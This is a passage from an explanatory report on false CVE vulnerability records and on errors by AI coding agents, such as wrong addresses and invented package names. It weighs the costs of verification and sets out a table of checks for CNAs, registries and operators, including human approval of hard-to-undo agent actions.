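Several speakers at the CVE Program's forum wanted vulnerability reports to include more evidence when they are submitted. Galinkin called for researchers to confirm a finding and provide a credible demonstration before submitting it. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation and Stig Palmquist, who represented a group that tracks flaws in Perl packages, also asked for tests and proposed fixes. Jessy Ayala's team at the University of California, Irvine, is developing a program called MINT that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, which would have caught several of the SQLite records.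 The false HTTP/3 report to curl included demonstration code, so requiring a demonstration helps only if somebody runs it.

Truesec complains that nobody has overall responsibility for verifying vulnerabilities, and in the SQLite case each organisation relied on the one before it.

There is an economic argument for checking before publication. Suppose it takes a CNA two hours to test a claim, and 1% of claims are false. The CNA then spends 200 hours for each false record it stops. If each company that receives a false record wastes half an hour on it, the test saves time overall once the record would reach more than 400 companies:

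200 hours / 0.5 hours = 400 companies

SQLite's users far exceed that number, but many records concern obscure software. A CNA with little time should therefore test claims about widely used programs first. But the CNA has to do this testing itself, and the effort it saves is other people's. Cybersecurity Dive reports that speakers at two conferences in August said they were seeing more vulnerability reports than ever before, some of them completely inaccurate.

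Developers of models and agents can reduce the errors that reach everyone else. Agent developers could require an agent to search for an address before fetching it. This measure has the clearest support, because the coding agent that Spira and colleagues tested seldom gave a wrong address when it searched.

| Measure | Who would act | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Search before fetching a project | Agent developers | Tests of agents that chose to search; no trial of a fixed rule |
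| Allow only registered package names | Whoever runs the model | Trial on small models, which did not test whether the names were suitable |
| Allow only approved packages | Operators | Judgement |
| Delay new packages | Operators | Judgement |
| Compare copied indicators exactly with the source | Operators | Judgement, based on how exact matching works |
| Reserve likely false names | Registries | Estimates from model tests; no trial of reservation |
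| Test claims before publishing a CVE record | CNAs | Judgement, supported by the SQLite case |
| Require approval for actions that are hard to undo | Operators | Judgement, supported by official guidance |

The operator should keep the final decision, because no registry or CNA can perform an identity check for somebody else's request. But an operator with a small staff can't test every CVE record, so CNAs shouldn't substitute the operator's checks for their own.

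### Delay, new packages and unconfirmed flaws

At the CVE Program's forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. About 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, though people still reviewed them all.

This is a good argument when the repair is an upgrade that the supplier has tested and the company can easily reverse. It is weaker when an agent writes new code, because a person still had to change one fix in five. A program can check existence and identity in seconds, so most of the delay comes from content checks, which an operator can reserve for the riskiest actions. Schipper's agents proposed 34 different package names in a month, few enough for a person to review, particularly if approved names don't need another review.

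Strict checks also block legitimate new packages, and waiting periods most affect developers who have no reputation yet. Blocking all new packages would also delay urgent security fixes. An operator can instead have a person review a new package, or let the agent try it on a machine that holds no passwords and cannot reach the company's network. If the supplier itself announces that a new version fixes a confirmed flaw, the operator could shorten the wait.

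Requiring the supplier's confirmation would cause a more serious problem, since some real vulnerabilities never get it. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that overloaded suppliers may struggle to validate findings in time. Some suppliers have gone out of business, and others have a commercial reason to deny a flaw. Under the CVE Program's rules, if a supplier that acts as a CNA doesn't respond within 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, a higher-level body must decide whether the flaw exists and, if so, have another CNA assign a number.

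An agent should treat a supplier's silence about a reported flaw as missing evidence, not as a denial. If the flaw appears in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the company should act without waiting for the supplier. Otherwise, it can limit access to the affected program and watch for attacks while somebody tests the claim. These steps also have drawbacks, so a person should set a date for reviewing them.
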